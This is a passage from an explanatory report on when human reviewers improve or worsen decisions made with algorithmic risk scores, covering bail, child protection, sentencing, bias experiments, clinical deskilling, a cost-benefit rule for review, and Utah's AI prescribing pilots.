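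The data clearly favoured the judge over the score alone only if a false alarm was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. If the two were counted as equally bad, the result was ambiguous for defendants as a whole, though the score alone made significantly more errors for non-white defendants. The data did not clearly favour the score at any weighting between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1.

When the tool's recommendation differed from the judge's decision, the tool's was usually harsher, which could account for its extra false alarms. As in the invented example, a lenient reviewer can raise fewer false alarms than a strict tool without being better at telling who is risky. Raising the tool's threshold for recommending cash bail might have removed much of the judge's advantage. The result is therefore compatible with the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, who held the release rate constant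 and compared only the rankings.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the score. The rule they found would show it only for defendants who have high scores for both missing court and new arrests, and who are also flagged for violence. This rule would prevent about one error in every 100 cases.

### Social workers in Colorado

A trial in child protection had more encouraging results. *Better Together?*, in its February 2026 version, describes the trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of abuse or neglect in a large Colorado county. Researchers assigned households at random, so children from the same home were in the same group. For one group, the teams deciding whether to investigate could look up a score from 1 to 20, like Allegheny County's, while for the other they worked as before.

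Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index improved slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value just under 0.05. They had chosen the six measures before seeing the results, but not the method of combining them. None of the six measures was statistically significant at the 5% level by itself, and the result was weaker when the researchers counted visits instead.

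Two other findings make chance a less likely explanation. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not. For some families in the score group, the software was down when the team tried to use it, and their children fared about the same as those in the group without scores. The evidence that the tool reduced harm is reasonably good, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

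The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, because the children they turned away when they had the score suffered less harm afterwards than those turned away without it. They were not following the score, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without it and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it.

Notes from the team meetings suggest how this happened. The score summarised a family's history with the agency, which staff would otherwise have had to piece together from records. Teams with the score wrote somewhat more about who had custody, who else lived in the home, and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The score may have freed staff to think about the current report, but the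 researchers could not rule out that it merely reminded them to consider the family's past.

### Would the Colorado tool have done better alone?

State law requires an investigation in some cases regardless of the score, so the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided. The researchers instead estimated the result using the children whose teams had no score. They ranked these children by risk and assumed the agency would investigate the top 30%.

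- Where the team and the algorithm would have made the same decision, the researchers used what actually happened to the child.
- Where the team investigated but the algorithm would not have, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm.
- Where the algorithm would have investigated but the team did not, they improved the child's outcome by an assumed amount and tried a range of values.

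Assuming that skipped investigations do no harm favours the algorithm, since some of those children presumably needed help. Even with that assumption, the algorithm alone was estimated to do no better than teams with the score, unless an investigation had an implausibly large benefit. Teams with the score did slightly better on average, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone. Their estimates of harm make that plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the score helped the teams.

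A less drastic option would be to require an investigation for the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and about 0.1 above average when they could. A compulsory rule might therefore have helped a great deal before the tool was introduced, but teams achieved most of that benefit once they could see the score and use it as they wished.

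### Two other tests in child protection

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. With the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

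This trial supports giving staff a score, but it did not test whether they should be free to override it. The outcome is also harder to interpret than an injury in a hospital record. Foster care removes a child from the family that prompted the earlier reports, so the placements themselves could explain some of the fall. In Colorado, injuries appeared to fall although the number of repeat reports did not change significantly. The researchers there consider repeat reports a noisy measure of harm because a report depends on who happens to see the child.

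A larger study found that a score can have little effect once staff are used to it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined a western American county where, because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. It used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and handled more of the remaining cases through a less intrusive procedure. They did not treat high-risk reports differently, and the effects faded over time.

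Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool, so the modest findings do not come from a hostile critic. But the study's main results are about what the teams decided, and they cannot show whether children were safer. A return to old habits would be a loss only if the new decisions had been better.

### Why the results differ

The four main field studies do not all address the same question.

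| Setting | Did seeing the score help? | Did people with the score do better than the algorithm alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 62 bail judges, mid-Atlantic city | Not tested | Usually worse at the same release rate (estimate) |
| One bail judge, Dane County | No significant change | Fewer false alarms, no clear difference in misses (estimate) |
| Social work teams, Colorado | Probably, judging by hospital records | No clear difference in harm (estimate) |
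| Supervisors, Northampton County | Yes, judging by later reports | Not a trial arm |

The people in these studies also differed in how much information they had that the algorithm lacked. In Colorado, the tool did not use the current allegation, so a family with no history could get a low score even if a caller had just described sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate. Staff knew what the tool left out, so they had an obvious reason to depart from the score in particular cases. The Allegheny screeners who resisted wrong scores were in a similar position.

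A few extra lines in a written report were enough for some of the bail judges to beat the algorithm, but most of the judges used them badly. Extra information can make an override useful, but only if it bears on the outcome and the reviewer gives it roughly the right weight. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which an algorithm's predictions improved decisions on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

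Team discussion may have helped in Colorado, but the evidence for this is weak. About five people considered each report and had to agree on a decision, so one person's odd reaction to yesterday's case was less likely to determine the result than it would be with a bail judge, who decides alone. But the benefits for children were not clearly greater in larger teams, and the researchers did not assign team sizes at random. The county where the effects faded also used teams.

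Overriding a good algorithm does more harm than overriding a poor one. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool locally, tested it on its own defendants and updated it several times. The tool predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine learning model, so judges who ignored its ranking could lose a good deal of accuracy. In Dane County, the judge was overriding a national tool whose recommendations led to more false alarms than the judge's own decisions.

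An algorithm that predicts accurately may still be a poor guide to action. The Colorado tool had an AUC of 0.76, higher than most pretrial tools, yet the teams did well without following its ranking. It predicted which children a court would remove from home, while the teams had to decide which children an investigation would help. Many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have achieved little. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had to decide something closer to what an algorithm predicts, because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Predicting less accurately than the algorithm is a more serious fault when the decision depends almost entirely on the outcome being predicted.

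The Colorado software also displayed a score without recommending an action, whereas both bail tools recommended one. A recommendation can influence people apart from the information in it, as Albright found among bail judges (*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). None of these trials compared the two forms of advice directly, so we don't know how much the form contributed to the different results.

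### Deciding who may override

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every decision-maker. Forcing all 62 judges to follow the algorithm would have improved most judges' results but worsened those of the best judges. Ideally, a court would let the best judges override the algorithm freely and limit overrides by the others.

These judges are hard to identify. The average judge in the study handled about 610 cases in three and a half years and released roughly 500 defendants. At a misconduct rate of 16%, that judge's measured rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the algorithm. A court that ranked its judges after three years would therefore misclassify many of them, and it would need even longer to assess judges who hear fewer cases.

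Choosing judges by background would not work much better. Former police officers did worse on average, but that says little about any one of them, and none of the other characteristics predicted performance. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on relevant facts that the algorithm does not use, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but they did not test such training. The factors that the better judges say they consider may also not explain their accuracy.

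A court could learn more by recording the reason for each override and pooling the results across judges. If judges cited a defendant's untreated addiction in 800 overrides, an analyst could examine those cases together even if no judge had made more than 20 of them. Because of selective labels, the court still could not see how defendants jailed against the algorithm's advice would have behaved if released, so it would learn more directly about its lenient overrides than its harsh ones.

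## Do human reviewers add biases of their own?

Suppose a tool raises 100 false alarms in each of two groups, and a reviewer catches 60 of them in the first group but only 20 in the second. False alarms fall from 200 to 120, so the reviewer has made decisions more accurate. But the second group now has twice as many false alarms as the first, when the tool alone gave both groups the same number. An agency that counted only total errors would see the improvement and miss the new disparity.

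Critics of case review object that reviewers may add biases of their own. Even a reviewer who is not hostile to anyone could do so by giving one kind of defendant the benefit of the doubt more readily, or by trusting a score more when it fits a stereotype.

### A bail recommendation in Kentucky

Kentucky has used formulas to rate defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). In 2011 the formula added up points for 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant already had a case pending. Court staff converted the total into a low, moderate or high rating, then described the case to a judge by phone. The judge decided within minutes whether to require money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail. McKay describes a man arrested there in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

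In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges require no money from anyone with a low or moderate rating. The formula did not change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". About 90% of defendants qualified for leniency under the law, but before it judges had been lenient in only 32% of cases.

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off for a high rating with those just above it, before and after the law. In the April 2025 version of the study, the recommendation raised the share of these marginal defendants who received lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of about 16%, a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

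An earlier version, from March 2024, also compared defendants by race. Before the law took effect, Black and White defendants with low or moderate ratings received lenient bail at similar rates. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, and a gap appeared even between people with identical scores.

If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to receive lenient bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so the judges' departures from the recommendations account for almost two-thirds of it.

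Most of this gap arose because judges with more Black defendants on their lists followed the recommendation less often for all defendants, not because individual judges treated Black and White defendants differently. When Albright allowed for each judge's response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

In an invented example, two judges each hear 1,000 cases that qualify for leniency. The first judge has 50 Black defendants and follows the recommendation 60% of the time. The second has 400 Black defendants and follows it 40% of the time. Neither judge considers race, yet 52% of White defendants receive lenient bail, compared with only 42% of Black defendants.

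Kentucky's judges are elected, and Albright suggests that those in racially mixed areas may expect the recommendation to protect them less from public criticism if a released defendant commits a crime. Other explanations are possible. The link between a judge's caseload and response to the law was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural, so it may partly reflect other differences between urban and rural courts.

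The racial comparison comes from an earlier draft, because Albright left it out of the main text of the 2025 version. But in a 2018 study of the same law, Megan Stevenson also traced the change in racial gaps to differences between courts.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges systematically departed from this advice, and that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

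The study's *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) measures how sentences varied among people with the same score. The figures below are converted from its results and also account for the judge, the sentence the state's guidelines recommended, and a second risk score that used race as a predictor.

| Characteristic of the defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Black | 13% longer |
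| Young | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |

The margin of error for Black defendants runs from about 6% to 19%. Unlike most of the gap in Kentucky, this difference remained when the researchers compared defendants sentenced by the same judge.

Not all of these departures are biases. Young people reoffend more often, so the score counted youth heavily against them. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than one based on the score may accept the score's estimate of risk and still think the shorter sentence is fairer.

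Judges' discretion protected young defendants from much of the tool's effect. In a draft of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) estimated that the tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones. If judges had always followed its recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points.

No similar principle could justify longer sentences for Black defendants. The researchers added the second score because judges might have been responding to differences in risk that the official score missed. This is a weak test because the second score, with an AUC of only 0.59 compared with 0.58 for the official one, could account for very little of what a judge might know about risk. The records may also omit other relevant facts about a case.

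Virginia's judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the tool was introduced, so a racial difference at the same score does not show that the tool made sentencing more unequal. The 2019 draft reports no detectable change in racial disparities across the state, though its estimates do not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient with high-scoring defendants who were White.

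### Experiments on race and stereotypes

Court records cannot show what a judge would have decided in an otherwise identical case with a defendant of a different race, so researchers have run experiments in which they control what participants see.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict the risk posed by criminal defendants, and showed some of them a risk tool's estimates. Seeing the estimates led participants to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for White defendants. These were members of the public whose answers did not affect real defendants, so the study is a reason to check whether judges show the same pattern but does not prove that they do.

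Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it in the second experiment, which had 904 participants. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, so replacing the algorithm with an expert adviser would not have solved the problem.

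The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can reduce this bias. But the experiment could not compare officials before and after the scandal, and civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

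### Bias for and against the machine

Reviewers can also be biased about the algorithm itself, trusting it too much or too little because it is a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) named the second tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants in their experiments chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so seen some of its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Participants lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

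This is a problem for outcome checking. If an agency tells its staff how many false alarms the tool raised last year, but not how many they would have raised without it, they may start to ignore a tool that makes better predictions than they do.

A recent experiment found the opposite tendency, but only for one kind of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review the grade on a piece of student work. Every teacher saw a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The researchers randomly varied two things:

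- whether the grade supposedly came from a colleague or from an algorithm;
- whether it was too harsh, because the work deserved 8, or too lenient, because the work deserved 2.

A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out the right grade. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's grade was from the right one.

| Suggested grade | Average error, "colleague" label | Average error, "algorithm" label |
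|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the grade was too harsh, the algorithm label increased the remaining error by 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers such as age, education and usual strictness. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, although the margin of error was wide.

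Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the grader's ability. This explanation is less certain than the result, because the teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after choosing a grade, and because the paper also reports that they rated human graders as more able in both situations.

The effect appeared among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not clearly among other teachers. The differences between these subgroups are uncertain, but the results give an agency no reason to assume that its most technically confident staff will be the best at correcting an algorithm.

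Grading with a checklist is much simpler than predicting whether someone will reoffend, and one survey question has no consequences for a student. But the experiment isolates the effect of the label, because the work and the suggested grade were otherwise identical. If caseworkers behave the same way, they will be slower to correct an overly severe risk score when it comes from software.

### Child welfare workers who narrowed the gap

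Defenders of human review reply that reviewers can also make an algorithm's decisions more equal. Their main example is a 2022 study of Allegheny County by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The figures below come from Stapleton and colleagues' repeat of that analysis and cover referrals in which workers could decide whether to investigate.

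| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Following the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more families of both races, which could make its racial gap look larger. But the gap would have been larger in relative terms too, with Black children 36% more likely than White children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% when workers decided with its help. The simulation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which held the overall investigation rate constant, also suggests a larger gap under the tool alone.

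The workers kept the tool from widening the existing gap but did little to narrow it.

It is unclear whether this made decisions more or less accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right 4.5 percentage points more often than workers using it. With the new data, the tool alone was right 2 points less often, and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better. They measured accuracy against the outcomes the tool was built to predict, although interviews showed that workers were trying to judge something else.

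A tool can also reduce bias in its users' decisions. *Better Together?* reports that, in the Colorado child protection trial, giving teams the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

### How biases offset or compound each other

Whether a reviewer makes decisions more equal or less equal depends on the tool's bias as well as the reviewer's. Suppose the outcome is equally common in two groups of 1,000 people, but a tool flags 300 in group A and 200 in group B. Reviewers can cancel flags.

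| Flags raised by the tool (A, B) | Share cancelled by reviewers (A, B) | Flags left (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 200 | 25%, 25% | 225, 150 | 75 more in A |
| 300, 200 | 40%, 10% | 180, 180 | None |
| 300, 200 | 10%, 40% | 270, 120 | 150 more in A |
| 200, 200 | 40%, 10% | 120, 180 | 60 more in B |

Reviewers who cancel the same share of flags in both groups leave much of the tool's bias in place. Those who are more lenient towards group A offset it completely, and those who are more lenient towards group B make it worse. In the last row, the developer has fixed the tool but the reviewers are still more lenient towards group A, so the fix creates a new gap in the opposite direction. An organisation should therefore recheck the final decisions after any change to the model, even one that makes it fairer.

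Equal totals can also hide mistakes about individuals. If 100 of group A's 300 flags were correct and reviewers cancelled 120 at random, they would cancel about 40 correct flags. The groups would then have the same number of flags, but some of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

Biases can compound even when reviewers have no prejudice against a group. If a tool tends to overestimate risk in group A, its harsh errors will fall mostly on that group. Reviewers who behaved like the Greek teachers would be slow to correct a machine's harsh errors for any group, so group A would suffer most.

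Reviewers may also learn a tool's bias. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of dark and light cells, with advice from a system that was wrong about one mixture of the two. They made errors on that mixture and almost none on the others, and kept making the same errors after the advice stopped. In such a case, withdrawing a biased tool would not immediately remove its effects.

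A warning seems to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a later experiment in which 93% of the people who received a warning said they had noticed errors in the advice, compared with 82% of those who received none. People who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to rate it as more helpful, so asking reviewers whether a tool is useful is a poor way to find out whether it is misleading them.

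### Measuring bias in overrides

Human bias is easier to study when officials use a predictive tool than when they decide without one, because the tool gives a fixed recommendation to compare their decisions with. If an organisation records each score, recommendation, final decision and reviewer, along with the group of the person being assessed, an analyst can see how often reviewers depart from the same recommendation for people in different groups.

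The analyst should count harsh and lenient overrides separately. A reviewer who overrides 20% of recommendations in both groups might be making one group's decisions more lenient and the other's more severe. The analyst should also compare people with similar scores, as in the Virginia study, because reviewers may override borderline recommendations more often and one group may have more of them.

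Analysts can run this check before outcomes are known. If reviewers cancel 20% of flags in one group and 30% in another, an analyst needs about 290 flags from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false signal. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% takes about 1,090 flags from each.

The analyst should then repeat the comparison for each reviewer or office. In the invented Kentucky example, the combined records would show a gap of 10 percentage points, but each judge's records would show none. Training the two judges to avoid racial prejudice would not reduce the gap. To reduce it, the court would need to get them to follow the recommendation at more similar rates.

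A difference in override rates still does not prove bias. If a tool overestimates risk in one group, reviewers should cancel more of that group's flags. Outcomes can help show whether reviewers are biased. Suppose judges release some defendants whom the tool had flagged for detention, and 10% of the Black defendants they release miss court, compared with 20% of the White defendants. The judges may have required stronger evidence of low risk before releasing a Black defendant.

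Even this comparison can mislead, because it uses averages. Suppose a judge releases everyone with a risk below 30%, regardless of race. If most of the people released from one group have a risk of 5% and most of those released from the other have a risk of 25%, the two groups' average outcomes will differ even though the judge applied the same standard to both. The analyst would need to compare the riskiest people the judge released from each group, and there may be few of them.

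An organisation can test its reviewers more directly by copying the design of the teacher experiment. It could take old case files, change only the stated source of the score or a detail that suggests the person's race, and give the different versions to reviewers at random. If the reviewers' decisions differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would have to come from the detail that changed.

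## What does human checking cost, and when is it worth it?

At 20 minutes a file, reviewing the 1,800 people whom the invented tool flags takes 600 hours. Reviewing the other 8,200 takes about 2,700 more. Staff time is the most obvious drawback of checking predictions, but there are others. A patient may go without medicine, or a family without help, while a file waits for a reviewer. Reviewers overturn some correct decisions. People who rely on a tool for long enough may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check.

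Collecting outcomes costs money too. When a decision prevents an outcome from being observed, an organisation may have to pay experts to estimate what it would have been. In the study of cardiac arrest patients, this took more than 1,000 hours.

### Losing skill through reliance on a tool

The best-known evidence that AI can erode doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

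*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The margin of error for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

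Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who grow used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records don't capture. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

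One result in the study is hard to explain by skill loss alone. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before it arrived. Earlier trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials overestimated the benefit because the doctors in their comparison groups had already lost some skill.

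The study also covered only one product and a few months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The result is a good reason for hospitals to occasionally measure how well doctors work without the software. It is weaker evidence about judges or caseworkers, who forecast events instead of looking for growths on a screen.

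### When a review pays for itself

Whether to review a case depends on how often the algorithm is wrong, how well reviewers correct it and how much each kind of mistake matters. A review is worth its cost when:

p × h × L1 − (1 − p) × f × L2 > c

- p is the chance that the algorithm's decision is wrong.
- h is the chance that a reviewer fixes a wrong decision.
- f is the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct one.
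- L1 is the loss from the error a reviewer might fix.
- L2 is the loss from the error a reviewer might introduce.
- c is the cost of one review, including any harm from delay.

The first product is the average harm a review prevents, and the second is the average harm it causes. For a flagged case, L1 is the harm of a false alarm and L2 is the harm of a miss, because a reviewer who cancels a correct flag causes a miss. For an unflagged case, the two are reversed.

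If the losses are equal and reviews cost nothing, the rule simplifies to p > f / (h + f). If reviewers fix 40% of wrong decisions and spoil 5% of correct ones, they improve decisions only where the algorithm is wrong more than 11% of the time. In the invented example, the algorithm is wrong in 78% of flagged cases but only 7% of unflagged ones, so reviewers improve decisions on flagged cases and worsen them on the rest.

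| | 1,800 flagged cases | 8,200 unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 1,400 false alarms | 600 misses |
| Errors that reviewers fix | 560 | 240 |
| Correct decisions that reviewers spoil | 20 | 380 |
| Change in errors | 540 fewer | 140 more |
| Change in harm if a miss is ten times as bad | 360 units less | 2,020 units less |

In the last row, a unit is the harm done by one false alarm, and a miss counts as 10 units. Among flagged cases, reviewers prevent 560 false alarms but introduce 20 misses, a net gain of 360 units. Among unflagged cases, they prevent 240 misses but introduce 380 false alarms, a net gain of 2,020 units. The priority therefore reverses, and an agency that worries mainly about misses should start with the cases the tool did not flag.

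The reversal is smaller per hour of work because there are many more unflagged files. An average review prevents 0.25 units of harm in the unflagged group and 0.20 in the flagged group. The two figures would be equal if a miss were about nine times as bad as a false alarm. Before counting staff time, reviewing unflagged cases does more good than harm once a miss is about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

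The rule can make review look better than it is if the agency has set the wrong threshold. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, reviewing every flag reduces the tool's errors from 2,000 to 1,460, but flagging nobody would produce only 1,000 errors and need no reviewers. An agency that weighs the two errors equally should not flag people with a 22% risk. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, flagging nobody causes 10,000 units of harm, compared with 7,400 for the tool alone and 5,020 if people review every case.

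Few organisations know their own h and f, and modest differences in them matter. The volunteers who compared faces rejected a third of genuine matches. If f is that high, and a wrong override does as much harm as a missed error, review does more harm than good unless the software is wrong more than a quarter of the time, even if reviewers catch every error. Review also prevents less harm if reviewers lose skill. If reliance on the tool reduced h by a fifth, about the relative fall in the Polish study, reviewing all 10,000 cases would prevent 1,788 units of harm instead of 2,380.

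Because the rule adds up harm across everyone, an agency should also apply it separately to each group it is concerned about.

### Reviewing the borderline cases

An agency can often do better by choosing which cases to review according to their predicted risk than by reviewing every flagged case or every unflagged one. Suppose a false alarm does $1,000 of harm, a miss does $10,000 and a review costs $250. Reviewing all the flagged cases would cost more than the harm it prevented ($450,000 against $360,000), and so would reviewing all the unflagged ones ($2.05 million against $2.02 million).

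The gain is much larger for some people than for others. For an unflagged person whose risk is r, a review prevents on average this many units of harm:

r × 0.40 × 10 − (1 − r) × 0.05

That exceeds the cost of a review, 0.25 units, once the risk is above about 7%. For a flagged person, the gain is:

(1 − r) × 0.40 − r × 0.05 × 10

This exceeds the cost when the risk is below about 17%. The agency should therefore review people whose predicted risk is between 7% and 17% and skip the clearer cases. If the scores follow bell curves as before and are well calibrated, about 4,000 of the 10,000 people are in that range. Reviewing them would cost $1 million and prevent about $1.49 million of harm.

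This saves less work when reviews are cheap. At $100 each, the range of risks worth reviewing widens to between 4% and 33%, which includes about 8,400 people. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 assigns few people a risk so high or so low that a review is pointless.

Selecting cases for review by predicted risk also fails when a score is wrong but far from borderline. In Allegheny County, if the faulty queries had turned a family's history into zeros, the family might get a score well below any borderline range, so no reviewer would open the file.

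A pilot in Utah offers some evidence on how much such selection misses. In January 2026, software from the company Doctronic began processing prescription renewals. It recommends a treatment decision instead of predicting an outcome, but it selects cases for review in a similar way. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the software to pass a case to a doctor if the case is complex or the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

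Doctors reviewed the other cases as well during the first phase, so the state could see what selective review would have missed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the software referred 28% of requests to a doctor and recommended renewal for the other 72%. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%.

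Out of every 100 requests, about nine went to a doctor unnecessarily. If doctors had seen only the referred cases, another six or seven would have gone through without information that a doctor wanted. These would not necessarily have been mistakes, because the patients might have been fine without the extra test.

### Random samples

Reviewing a random sample can find errors among cases that seem clear-cut, but it fixes few of them directly. A reviewer who reads 5% of the invented tool's unflagged files would open 410, including about 30 misses, and correct 12 of those misses if h is 40%. The main benefit is information about how often reviewers disagree with the tool and about faults that affect many cases.

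Suppose a prescribing system handles 1,000 requests a month, a fault makes 1% of its decisions wrong, and doctors review a random tenth of the decisions. If doctors recognise 40% of the faulty decisions they review, they have about a one-in-three chance of discovering the fault in any month. Over six months the chance rises to about 91%, but by then the fault has affected around 60 patients. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to control small, reversible harms, but a poor way to prevent rare, deadly ones.

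### Checks that loosen as evidence grows

An organisation can also start by reviewing everything and review less as the evidence improves. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the state approved such a system, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments with three stages of physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that the software can choose only from preapproved treatments, which exclude oral drugs, and does not handle severe acne.

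Utah has arranged similar stages for Doctronic and for Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce lists the terms for Legion, and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives Nolla's terms, which come from the company's own announcement.

| Pilot | Doctors approve each case first | Doctors review each case afterwards | Doctors review a sample |
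|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month |

Nolla can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. Even in the last stage, a doctor reviews every case that involves a side effect or a referral. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the later stages slightly differently, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

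The review rule supports loosening checks in this way. When p is low, reviewers have few errors to fix and may wrongly change many correct decisions, so reviewing everything can make decisions worse as well as slower. Delay also matters more where doctors are scarce. Doctronic noted in its application that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county.

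But early stages can be too small to establish that p is low. If doctors' long-run rate of agreement with Nolla's software were only 93%, the software would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement among 100 patients. If none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Legion must meet a stricter standard of more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that standard, though the state may measure agreement differently in the two pilots.

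Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Doctors who see the software's proposal first may accept it too readily, and two doctors can agree on the wrong drug. Final outcomes are a better test, but Utah has put off measuring most of them. After about three months of the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

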